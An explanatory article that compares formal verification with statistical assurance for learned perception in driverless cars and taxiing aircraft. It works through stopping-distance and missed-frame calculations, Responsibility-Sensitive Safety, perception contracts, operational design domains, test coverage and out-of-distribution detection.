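# Whether learned perception can be formally verified or only statistically assured

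## What learned perception is, and what the two sides say about it

Learned perception is the part of a driverless car, an aircraft or a robot that estimates what is around the machine from raw sensor readings, usually from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). It is nearly always a deep neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions or even billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the examples well, so nobody sets them by hand. The trained network might report a pedestrian 22 metres ahead, or an aircraft 1.5 metres left of the centreline, and other software brakes or steers accordingly.

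Two kinds of evidence can help decide whether such a machine is safe enough to go into service. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification in every case the model covers. The specification states precisely what the system must and must not do. Statistical assurance is a claim, with a stated confidence, about how often the system fails, based on a sample of tests or ordinary operation. Researchers disagree about how much of perception can be formally verified and whether testing alone could ever be enough.

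### One step of the loop, and two examples

Perception feeds a controller, the controller moves the vehicle, and the movement changes what the sensors pick up next, forming a closed loop. Four equations describe one step of this loop, in the notation of *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025). The table applies them to a city car that must detect obstacles and to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway.

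| | City car | Taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| True state s | distance to the nearest obstacle, own speed | sideways distance c from the centreline, heading |
| Environment e | low sun, rain, a dirty lens, a dark coat | cloud, wet surface, tyre marks over the paint |
| Observation o = g(s, e) | camera image, lidar scan | camera image |
| Estimate ŝ = h(o) | estimated distance to the obstacle | estimated c and heading |
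| Control action u = π(ŝ) | brake or keep going | steering command |
| Next state s′ = f(s, u) | new distance and speed | new position and heading |

The environment e stands for everything that changes the image without changing the state. The true state s is the ground truth, which the running system never has. If the car had the real distance to the cyclist, it would not need a detector. Without that distance, it also cannot raise an alarm whenever the estimate ŝ is too far from s.

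Peper and colleagues treat the controller π and the vehicle's motion f as known, and the sensor g and the network h as black boxes. Most of the dispute is about g and h. Nobody has an exact equation for how sunlight on wet asphalt appears to a sensor, and h was learned from data rather than written by hand.

An error in one estimate can also make later estimates worse. If the network places the aircraft a metre too far left, the controller steers right, the next image shows the centreline from an angle that may be rare in the training data, and the next estimate may be worse. For the car, the length of an error matters more than the number of errors. At 50 km/h, the car travels about half a metre if a detector running at thirty frames a second misses a cyclist for one frame, and about 14 metres if it misses the cyclist for thirty frames in a row. *The missing link* (2021), which develops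 a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) for perception components, contains a similar example in which an oncoming vehicle is misplaced over several consecutive frames, so the car computes the wrong speed for it and a left turn becomes hazardous. An accuracy score on separate photographs is not enough to judge the safety of either the aircraft or the car.

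The aircraft is an easier problem than city traffic because it has one painted line and little else in view. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) doubt that anyone can even list all the variables needed to model rush-hour traffic.

### Why nobody can check perception like ordinary code

The city car's braking rule is to brake if the distance to the obstacle is less than the stopping distance plus a margin. A reviewer can compare that line with the requirement and find any mistake. The network has no comparable rule to check, because no one has written down which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification of a module that tells humans from other objects could be.

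The size of the input adds to the difficulty. A modest colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Almost all of these images are noise that no camera will ever record, but no one has a formula that separates the realistic ones from the rest. Testing all the possible images, or even a noticeable share of them, is infeasible.

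Proof tools have trouble with h as well. Proving even simple properties of a neural network is an NP-complete problem, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. In their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) conclude that most realistic, state-of-the-art networks are too large to verify formally. They add that developers keep retraining their networks as new data arrive, and that how to carry a proof over from one version to the next is still an open question.

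### What a proof claims and what a test campaign claims

A proof about the taxiing aircraft shows that, for every starting position in a given set and every environment e that the model covers, no step of the loop takes the aircraft to a position with |c| > d, where d is the distance at which it leaves the taxiway. A single bad combination of position and light would refute this claim, however rare that combination is.

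Formal verification requires the verifier to pass whole sets of positions through the sensor at once, but a real camera photographs one position at a time. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) gives this as the reason for replacing the camera with a learned model, a function that produces an image for any state. The resulting proof is about the model, so it doesn't cover any real camera image that the model cannot produce.

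A test campaign supports a different claim, that with confidence 1 − α, the chance that a run takes the aircraft off the taxiway is at most p. The confidence is a property of the method, meaning that if the team repeated the whole campaign many times, at most a fraction α of the repetitions would produce a false bound. A great advantage of testing is that it can use the real camera and the real network without anyone needing to understand either of them. However, the tests must come from the same distribution E of environments as later operation, so a campaign run in dry summer weather doesn't support a bound for November. The usual calculations also assume that the runs are independent of one another.

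A formal proof can be about a probability, so the debate is not simply between certainty and probability. Mitra and colleagues express the taxiing requirement as a query about the probability that the aircraft eventually reaches |c| > d. A model checker, a program that explores every behaviour of a model, computes this probability exactly for its model. But the result depends on how often the network mistakes one position for another, and in the work they survey, those error rates are measured by counting the network's mistakes on a set of labelled images.

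### Who holds which position

The formal side has had a programme since July 2016, when the first version of the paper by Seshia and colleagues appeared. They describe a verifier that takes three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of the environment (a wider use of the letter than the distribution above) and a property Φ. It returns yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks Φ. They acknowledge that perception causes problems for all three inputs. Because the learned part lacks a specification, they propose specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is a precise requirement that does not mention the learned part. For the environment, they propose working out which assumptions are sufficient for the proof and having the vehicle monitor them as it drives. They also use "formal verification"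 to include simulation that searches for violations of a formal requirement, which a stricter reader would call testing.

Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues write that simulation and field trials work on full-scale systems but provide no guarantees. Mitra was blunter in Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*: "People carry out tests until they've exhausted their resources and patience." His method uses perception contracts, which are stated limits on how far ŝ may stray from s, tight enough to prove the loop safe. The magazine compares this to driving with a bad speedometer. A driver who knows that the needle is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends on the 5 mph bound being correct. Mitra's safety proof likewise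 depends on the network staying within its limits, and he describes the claim that a given network does so as a statistical guarantee.

Other work on the formal side has similar caveats. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, describe the verification of vision-based control as largely open. On an emergency-braking benchmark with colour images, for which no one had previously reported verification results, their procedure classified over 80% of the state space as safe or unsafe. This is real progress, but on a benchmark and with a learned model in place of the camera. They state that such a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful. According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), a key challenge for all research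 on perception-based controllers is the gap between simulation, where the true state is available, and deployment, where it is not.

Martin Fränzle, a computer scientist at the University of Oldenburg, doubted that the failures of learned perception could yet be modelled rigorously. In *What constitutes a viable statistical guarantee?*, his contribution to a December 2020 industry day of SafeTRANS (2020), a German transport-safety association, he wrote that knowledge of why object detectors fail, and of how their errors spread, is fragmentary. Rigorous modelling of the conditions behind critical errors and formal analysis of their consequences therefore seem "elusive goals, at least for the time being". BMW has acted on something like this view. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, by Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), describes the framework behind the regulatory approval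 of the company's first Level 3 system, which drives by itself under set conditions while a driver stays ready to take over. The paper lists systems engineering, risk analysis, Bayesian data analysis, the design of experiments and statistical learning among the framework's sources, but not formal verification.

Yet Fränzle's title is a question, and the rest of his abstract is about statistical testing, which he warned may be less straightforward than it looks. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) goes further, arguing that classical statistics become infeasible for cars that need no driver on standby (Levels 4 and 5). It suggests dividing traffic into classes of scenario and analysing each class separately. Hardly anyone in this literature argues that counting miles is enough.

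In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim, Sha and colleagues (2022) draw a more drastic conclusion, the "inherent unverifiability" of deep networks. They instead prove properties of a separate safety layer, a conventional lidar algorithm that can detect obstacles the network misses and trigger the brakes. They reason that a network learns correlations between training images and labels, whereas certification needs a causal account of how the input leads to the result. This argument for "inherent" is weaker than it sounds, because a trained network with fixed parameters is a fixed mathematical function, and verifiers have proved properties of small ones. However, no one can supply the theorem that would mean "this network recognises pedestrians". Bansal and colleagues waver on whether the limit is inherent, since they also write that such analysis has not been possible "yet". Their practical conclusion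 holds either way, because an assessor today will not receive a proof that a network of the size used in cars perceives correctly.

The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their slogans suggest. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues (2023) prove that the risk of misjudging a safety-critical condition can be far lower than the risk of a single misclassification. For example, a car might brake if either of two labels reports an obstacle. If both should report it, and each misses it once in a hundred times, both miss it once in ten thousand times, provided that the labels err independently. The theorem is about measured error rates and relies on that independence. Jan Peleska of the University of Bremen described another way to combine proof and statistics, for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains, at the SafeTRANS (2023) industry day. His method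 first analyses the network mathematically, dividing the possible images into finitely many classes that each receive a single verdict. It then uses a statistical test suite to estimate how likely a real obstacle is to fall into a class that training missed.

Peper and colleagues combine the two kinds of claim in one result. They build a model of the loop from recorded runs, with a range for each uncertain probability instead of a single figure, and use a model checker to compute the worst case over those ranges. They then use fresh data from a new environment to estimate how likely that environment is to lie within the ranges. The result is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. They have tried the method on a synthetic path-following task and on a toy problem in which a car rocks itself out of a valley, both much simpler than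 driving on a city street.

The two sides still disagree about what evidence is sufficient. The taxiing aircraft could have a proof covering every position on the taxiway under every modelled light level, and ten thousand test runs without an excursion, yet still meet a condition that neither the model nor the tests included, such as low sun on a wet surface creating a reflection that looks like a second centreline. Someone who trusts proofs would say that the assumptions were at least on paper, where a reviewer could have noticed that reflections were missing. Someone who trusts tests would answer that real taxiways produce conditions no modeller thought to write down, and that more varied runs would have found this one. Each is right about the other's weakness, and how much weight an assessor should give each argument depends on the component and where it will operate.

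An assessor judging a perception component therefore starts with what it must get right, since neither a proof nor a failure count means anything without a definition of failure. The assessor then identifies the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work, called its operational design domain (ODD), and how the vehicle will detect that it has left them. After that, the assessor can ask how low a failure rate the test record supports, what a certificate against small pixel changes adds, and whether any proof about the closed loop uses a camera model that matches the real camera. The rest of the vehicle has to address the remaining doubt, through redundant sensors, which help only to the extent that they fail independently, and a simpler monitor that can override the network. Crash and recall records show how such evidence has held up on the road, and standards and regulators limit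 what the assessor may accept.

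## Stating what the perception component must get right

The assessor should first write down the claim the evidence should support. A usable claim about the city car's obstacle detector names the driving conditions, the behaviour the car needs from the detector in those conditions, and the event that would show the claim to be false. "The detector is accurate" is too vague because it leaves these out.

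### Why the requirement cannot be about pixels

Engineers normally specify a function by stating which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried to do this for an Audi network that turns a camera image directly into the next point the car should drive to and its orientation there. One requirement they consider is that the network should never suggest steering strongly to the left when the road in the image "strongly bends to the right".

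The output half of this requirement is easy to formalise, because the output is a handful of numbers and "strongly to the left" is an inequality on them. The condition on the input has no such formula, because the same bend produces different pixel values at noon, at dusk and behind a lorry. A verifier could start from one photograph of a bend and let every pixel vary slightly, but that covers only images close to that photograph. It could also let every pixel take any value, but Cheng and colleagues report that this always yields counterexamples, such as images with no texture, which experts reject because they look nothing like what a camera records on the road.

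They learn the condition from examples. People label images according to whether the road bends to the right, and a second, small network learns to predict those labels from the values of neurons near the output of Audi's network. The verifier ignores the camera and all the earlier layers, and searches for any combination of those values for which the small network classifies the road as bending right while the main network steers far left. To exclude unrealistic combinations, the search covers only the ranges of values that occurred in the training data, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. While driving, the car has to check that the neurons' values stay within those ranges.

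With this method they proved, conditionally, that the network cannot suggest steering far left on a right bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, which would also take the car off the road. The small network did hardly better than chance at detecting traffic in the adjacent lanes, probably because the last layers had already discarded that information. The successful proof also has a gap, because it relies on the small network to define "bends to the right", and that network is itself a perception component that makes errors. If it overlooks a right bend in a fraction γ of images, the proof doesn't cover those images, and the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ.

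Nobody has since found a better pixel-level definition. *Connected Dependability Cage*, a 2026 paper on monitoring automated vehicles, calls the step from a goal such as classifying objects to pixel-level behaviour "a major open issue".

### Starting from the whole car

Seshia and colleagues would write the specification for the whole car rather than for its perception component, for example by requiring a minimum distance from every object. For testing the learned component itself, they think a "likely specification", inferred from how the system behaves, is good enough. Engineers can also derive what perception must deliver from the requirement on the car.

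Working back is easier because the resulting requirement relates the estimate ŝ to the true state s and does not involve the image. In Mitra and colleagues' lane-keeping example, it is unrealistic to specify lane markings by the colour density of pixels, but one can require the estimated distance from the lane centre to be within some r of the true distance. Their perception contracts are requirements of this kind. However, nobody can verify such a requirement by analysing the network alone, because the true distance is not one of its inputs. Checking it takes images with a measured true distance.

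Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe a useful way to state the result, as a contract that separates what a component may assume about its environment from what it must then deliver. The city car's detector might assume a dry road, a speed of at most 13.4 m/s (about 48 km/h) and obstacles visible from at least 45 m away. We can then calculate what it must deliver.

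### How many frames the detector may miss

Suppose the car is travelling at 13.4 m/s, needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It travels 13.4 × 0.5 = 6.7 m before the brakes act and 13.4² / (2 × 6) ≈ 15 m while braking, so it needs about 21.7 m to stop. If a stationary obstacle becomes visible at 45 m, the car can drive another 23.3 m, or 1.74 seconds, before it must start to react. At ten frames a second, the detector is certain to process 17 frames in that time. If it misses the obstacle in all 17, the car may no longer be able to stop, so it must detect the obstacle in at least one of them. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, a 2020 paper, uses the same reasoning in general form. If a car crosses a buffer of r metres at speed v and makes f estimates a second, it is guaranteed ⌊rf/v⌋ estimates, where the brackets mean rounding down.

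The number depends heavily on the assumptions. The table keeps the 45 m sight distance and the 0.5-second reaction time and varies the rest.

| Speed | Braking | Distance needed to stop | Distance to spare | Frames to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4 m/s | 6 m/s² | 21.7 m | 23.3 m | 17 |
| 13.4 m/s | 3 m/s² (slippery road) | 36.6 m | 8.4 m | 6 |
| 16.7 m/s | 6 m/s² | 31.6 m | 13.4 m | 8 |
| 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | 43.3 m | 1.7 m | 0 |

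At 20 m/s (72 km/h) the car has no spare frames, so a detector that was adequate in town is useless unless it can detect obstacles from further away. *MTBF Model for AVs*, a 2022 paper that derives a tolerable miss rate from a target failure rate for the vehicle, assumes that misses do not depend on speed, but notes that this holds only while the sensors' range exceeds the safe distance.

Average accuracy does not measure any of this. Imagine 100 approaches to an obstacle, each 17 frames long. One detector misses every second frame. It finds the obstacle in only about half the frames, but always within the first two, and the car stops in all 100 approaches. Another detector misses just 17 of the 1,700 frames, a detection rate of 99%, but all 17 are in the same approach and the car hits the obstacle. Recall, the usual score for a detector, is the share of real objects it finds, and it does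 not account for distance either. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) gives the example of an image with four objects, of which the detector finds two. Recall is 0.5 whether the two missed vehicles are the nearest or the furthest away.

Jack Weast of Intel asks whether identifying an object in 59 out of 60 frames should count as a failure. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), he argues that a sensing error matters only if it could lead to a safety incident such as a crash. Under the 17-frame rule, the single missed frame is harmless. But this argument works only for isolated misses, and one cause often produces misses in many frames. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a road test at 25 mph in which a person partly blocked the view of a stop sign. The car needed 19 m to stop and detected the sign so late that the situation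 became unsafe.

The rule also assumes that one detection is enough to make the car brake. In practice, software usually waits for several, since otherwise every momentary false detection would trigger the brakes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyzes an emergency-braking system that confirms a sign once the network has detected it in enough recent images. The engineers start from a safety objective for the system, choose the number of detections required so that the chance of failing to confirm a real sign stays below the objective, and from this derive how often the network may miss the sign in a single image.

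Tracking software also changes how many missed frames it takes to cause a collision. In a scenario from *The missing link*, a car is already braking for a stopped vehicle, and a tracker remembers the vehicle from frame to frame. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more make a collision unavoidable, so the detector must miss at least 14 frames to cause one. The safety case then treats any drive with 14 or more misses as hazardous, even if they are scattered. This errs on the safe side, because scattered misses would never make the tracker lose the vehicle.

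### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The stopping distance is a special case of a rule that three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed for all traffic. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), puts the legal duty of care into formulas. According to Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a car driving at speed v_r behind another at speed v_f must keep a distance of at least

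d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the response time, a the most the rear car may accelerate during it, b_min the least it must brake afterwards, and b_max the hardest braking it has to expect from the car in front. With v_f = 0 and a = 0, the formula gives the 21.7 m of the example. If the car might still be accelerating at 2 m/s² when the obstacle appears, it needs 24.2 m, and 17 frames shrink to 15.

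The proof that this distance is enough is by induction over time. The gap is dangerous when it is smaller than d_min. Once it becomes dangerous, the rear car has time ρ to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A collision can happen only after the gap has become dangerous, and at that moment the gap is just long enough for this response. Each dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. So the rear car never hits the front car, provided that the front car neither brakes harder than b_max nor reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of this part of RSS, for motion along the lane, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

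The proof assumes that the car has the correct gap and the correct v_f. For the software that chooses how to drive, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a "utopic sensing state" that represents the world faithfully, and they later list sensing mistakes among the remaining causes of accidents. A car that relies on estimates keeps a safe distance from where it estimates the other vehicle to be, which may not be a safe distance from the actual vehicle, and it can't apply the rule to a vehicle it hasn't detected. Their goal is fewer than one accident caused by sensing mistakes per billion hours of driving, which they hope to reach by combining independent sensing systems. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) adds that conditions can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle has followed the rules. For example, a car 25 m behind a stationary obstacle is safe by the formula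 if it can brake at 6 m/s², but if it drives onto a slippery patch that halves its braking, it needs 36.6 m.

RSS can still help to define a perception error. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a criterion that compares the actions RSS permits in the scene as perceived with those it permits in the true scene. Perception has created a risk if RSS permits an action in the perceived scene that it does not permit in the true one. Missing a cyclist fails this test because RSS permits the car to keep going in the perceived scene but not in the true one. The test requires the ground truth, so engineers can use it on recorded data but the car cannot use it on the road.

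### Errors that the 17-frame rule leaves out

The 17-frame rule covers only missed obstacles. *The missing link* has the same limit, as does *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which reuses its scenario.

A detector can also report phantom objects, which aren't there. One that reports an obstacle in every frame satisfies the 17-frame rule but keeps the car from ever moving. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), a simulated car with a detector tuned to miss few pedestrians was also more likely to stop when there was no pedestrian. Weast dismisses needless stops as a matter of comfort, since they cause no crash if the drivers behind keep a safe distance, but he says in the same paper that people often follow too closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count a phantom as potentially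 dangerous when the car brakes hard at high speed with another car behind it. The assessor should adopt their view and add a limit on needless hard braking to the claim.

A wrong velocity estimate can be as dangerous as a missed detection. Suppose the detector finds the stationary vehicle in every frame but reports that it is moving at 13.4 m/s. If the vehicle's maximum braking is assumed to be 8 m/s², RSS then requires a gap of only 10.4 m instead of 21.7 m. If the error lasts until the car reaches that gap, the car hits the vehicle at about 11.6 m/s, not much slower than it was driving. Small position errors can also matter. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car at 30 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead, and an error of 5 m, or about 3%, determines whether the vehicle appears to be in the car's lane or beside the road. The car must start braking at 3 m/s² at once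 if the vehicle is in its lane, but can drive past if it is beside the road.

Misclassifying an object matters when its class determines what it might do next. If the network labels a child at the kerb as a post, the software has no basis for slowing the car. A wrong class is harmless for an obstacle that stays where it is, since the car should stop for a bin as much as for a person. *EPSM* (2025) criticises the standard detection scores for neglecting both object type and velocity, so a good score does not rule out errors in either.

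The hardest omissions to repair are events that nobody listed. The rule applies to "an obstacle" that is visible from 45 m, and someone had to decide what counts as an obstacle. A cable across the road, a flooded underpass or a hole where the asphalt has collapsed may have no label in the training data and may not be covered by the requirement. The specification of the whole car still covers some of these cases. For example, "keep a minimum distance from every object" applies to the cable. It does not apply to the flooded underpass, which is not an object, so the car could drive into it without breaking any written rule.

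### Finding the weakest requirement automatically

An engineer can derive a requirement by hand for a car approaching one obstacle. With a more complicated controller, the engineer may write a requirement that is too weak to ensure safety or so strict that it rejects usable networks. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to derive the requirement for TaxiNet, an experimental network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from camera images.

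The analysis divides the aircraft's sideways position into three bands (within 2.7 m of the centreline, or further off to either side) and its heading into three (roughly straight, or more than about 11.7° to either side), giving nine possible estimates. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and within 35° of the centreline's direction. The analysis first checks that the controller is safe when every estimate is correct, which separates mistakes in the controller from mistakes in perception. It then allows the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and finds every sequence of states and estimates that ends in a violation. Finally, it traces each violation back to the last point where a different estimate could have prevented it, and forbids the estimate made there.

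The remaining assumption is the weakest one, which permits every pattern of errors that the rest of the system can tolerate. In the model, the aircraft is safe if and only if perception satisfies this assumption. The 17-frame rule is similar, since it forbids only an unbroken run of 17 misses at the start.

The resulting requirement can be lenient. If the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the centreline and pointing further right, the only safe command is to turn left, and three of the nine estimates produce it. One of the three is correct, and another has the right heading but places the aircraft on the centreline, so the network could be wrong by 7 m without harm. A test that compares each estimate with the ground truth would count this as a large error. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose training and testing networks against the lenient requirement, and their industrial partner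 uses it to help work out what to require of the network.

The method also takes little computation on this problem. With nine possible estimates, the model of the controller and the aircraft has 99 states, and a monitor built from the requirement has 7. With 303 possible estimates, the model has 92,709 states, the monitor has 301, and the program takes about 80 seconds. Applying the method to city traffic would also require a model of the other road users, and the paper acknowledges that the number of states can grow too fast for this kind of analysis.

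Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the real camera and network satisfy the requirement, so they suggest checking it while the aircraft taxis. Because the full requirement refers to the true state, which the aircraft cannot access, they generate a stricter version that refers only to the network's estimates. A monitor checks this version and stops the aircraft whenever a sequence of estimates could lead to a violation. To find out how often the monitor would intervene, they measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images and put them into a probabilistic model. With the monitor in place, the modelled aircraft never left the taxiway, but the probability of an intervention approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

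## Fixing the operating conditions and noticing when they are left

The 17-frame rule assumes a dry road, a limited speed and a clear view, so the assessor needs the city car's ODD in writing. Proofs and test records also hold only inside the ODD, so the car needs a way to notice when it has left.

### How an ODD is written

*Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) specifies how to write an ODD for cars at Levels 3 and 4. It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, lane markings), environmental conditions (weather, light, data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car itself). The developer states which values are inside the ODD, which are outside, and which are inside only if another condition is met. In one of the standard's examples, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in the rain.

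The boundaries have to be objective, such as "less than 2.5 mm of rain an hour" rather than "light rain", which people can interpret differently. Broad entries are risky because listing an attribute also includes every condition that falls under it. A developer who lists rainfall without a limit has declared that the car can handle rain of any intensity.

The frame calculation shows where to set a conditional speed limit for the city car. If a wet road halves the car's braking to 3 m/s², the car regains its 17 spare frames by slowing to 11.1 m/s, just under 40 km/h. Its ODD might look like this.

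| Attribute | Inside | Outside | How the car could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | mapped city streets | motorways, unpaved tracks | position and map |
| Speed | up to 13.4 m/s if dry, 11.1 m/s if wet | anything faster | wheel sensors |
| Rain | below 2.5 mm/h | heavier rain, snow | rain sensor, roughly |
| Light | day, or lit streets at night | unlit streets | light sensor |
| Visibility | obstacles visible from 45 m | fog, blocked views | no direct measurement |
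| Grip | braking of at least 3 m/s² | ice, oil | only once it brakes or slips |

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses an operational design domain (ODD) for a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the landing must take place in clear daylight, and the aircraft must be inside the "approach cone" of exactly one runway. The cone is a set of numerical ranges, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 10° of roll.

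ISO acknowledges that, in practice, no ODD covers everything that can occur where a car will work, so the car needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD.

### Why a measured failure rate depends on the mix of conditions

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives the role of the ODD a mathematical form. Let A(i) mean that input i satisfies the assumptions about the operating conditions, and let G(i) mean that the system's output for i satisfies its guarantee, for example that the estimated distance is close enough to the true one. Ideally, G(i) would hold for every input with A(i). Since nobody can prove this for a realistic system, Burton replaces it with a probability. Let P_ODD(i) be the probability that input i turns up in operation. The system is acceptably safe if

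[Σ P_ODD(i) over inputs where A and G hold] / [Σ P_ODD(i) over inputs where A holds] ≥ AC,

where AC is the lowest acceptable probability of meeting the guarantee.

The difficulty is that P_ODD, according to Burton, "can never be perfectly characterized" for something as complex as automated driving. A team can instead calculate the measured failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of inputs tested. This rate counts every tested input equally, so it matches the true rate only if the tests contain each condition about as often as real operation does.

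The failure rate measured in testing can be much lower than the rate in real driving. Suppose the city car's detector misses an obstacle in 1 of 100,000 approaches on clear days and in 1 of 1,000 on rainy nights. If rainy nights make up 1% of the test approaches, the team measures about one failure in 50,000. If they make up 10% of real driving, the true rate is about one in 9,200, more than five times worse. The difference comes only from the share of rainy nights, since the detector and the ODD are the same in both calculations and no test result was wrong.

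*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a detector trained on daytime images performs much worse at night. To account for such differences, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, split the ODD into situations, such as rain, low wind and night, and estimate the failure rate separately for each one. They then combine the estimates into an overall rate, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. When they applied this to a network that detects people in driving images, they found weak situations and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden.

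Their method also gives each estimate an uncertainty of W/(n + W), where n is the number of observations in that situation and W is a constant, usually 2 when the only outcomes are success and failure. With W = 2, the uncertainty falls from 1 with no observations to 0.1 with 18. An assessor can therefore see where a good overall score relies on little or no evidence. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. A rainy night on an empty street and a rainy night facing a row of headlights would need separate entries if the detector's failure rate differs between them.

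The mix of operating conditions also changes when a driverless taxi service moves to a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, asks what an insurer should charge for such a move, using data on 648 crashes of Waymo's taxis over about 116 million miles in four US metropolitan areas. More than 90% of the miles were in three of those areas. Even in the cities with data, Jang's model gives the local record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46 and takes the rest of the estimate from the pooled data. A new city has no local record, and its streets, pedestrians and traffic signals may differ from those of the others. Jang also treats each software release as a change in the risk, so miles driven by last year's version are only partial evidence about this year's.

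### How many combinations the tests can cover

If the mix of conditions is unknown, a team could try to test every combination of them. An ODD with ten attributes, such as rain, light, road type and traffic density, and five values for each has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Testing each for one hour would take about 1,100 years of continuous driving.

Pairwise testing is a common way to reduce the number of tests. The team requires only that every pair of values appears together in at least one test, for example heavy traffic with low sun, whatever the other eight attributes are. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 value pairs. One test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary. A standard construction covers all the value pairs in 45 tests.

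This greatly reduces the number of tests, but it can miss failures that need three conditions together. For example, the reflection of low sun on a wet surface, which looks like a second centreline, might mislead the taxiing aircraft described earlier only where the real line is worn. The ten attributes have 15,000 such triples of values, and 45 tests can cover at most 5,400 of them, so at least 64% of the triples never occur in the tests. Covering every triple takes at least 125 tests, and those can still miss a failure that needs four conditions.

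A covered combination has usually been tested only once. If the detector fails in 1% of approaches under some pair of conditions, a single test has a 99% chance of passing. Pairwise tests also don't estimate the failure rate in operation, because they include rare and common pairs about equally often. The five values are coarse, since one test in "moderate rain" represents every intensity in that range. An attribute that nobody listed varies only by accident.

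Burton wants test inputs that are representative of the ODD and can also expose failures. These aims conflict, because deliberately picking difficult cases makes the sample unrepresentative unless the team later corrects for how rare they are. It is simpler to run two campaigns, one that searches for failures and one that samples ordinary operation, and to report a failure rate only from the second. ISO also calls for tests at the boundary of the ODD and outside it, for example to check that the system does not engage there.

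### Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

While driving, the car can directly check measurable limits such as speed and position. For other conditions it relies mainly on its camera images, so engineers try to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are images unlike those used to train and test the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes several kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the appearance changes, as when a network trained by day works at night. In a semantic shift, the things to be recognised change, as when the car meets an animal that was not among the training classes. In a contextual shift, the surroundings of the whole task change, as in the paper's example of a car that takes a tunnel under a river because its planned bridge is closed.

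A detector of OOD inputs does not check whether the city car is inside its ODD. A snowy street is outside the ODD even if the training data contained plenty of snow, and a horse-drawn cart on a dry street at noon may be inside the ODD but absent from the data. The network can also fail on an ordinary image, which neither an OOD detector nor an ODD check is designed to catch.

**Score-based methods** use the network's own output. A classifier produces a number z_k for each class it knows and converts these into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). The detector takes the largest probability and raises an alarm if that is below a threshold. If the numbers for car, truck and pedestrian are 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 0.94 and the image passes. If they are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, it is 0.39 and the detector raises an alarm. But the probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes,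 so a horse that shares enough features with a truck can be classified as a truck with high probability.

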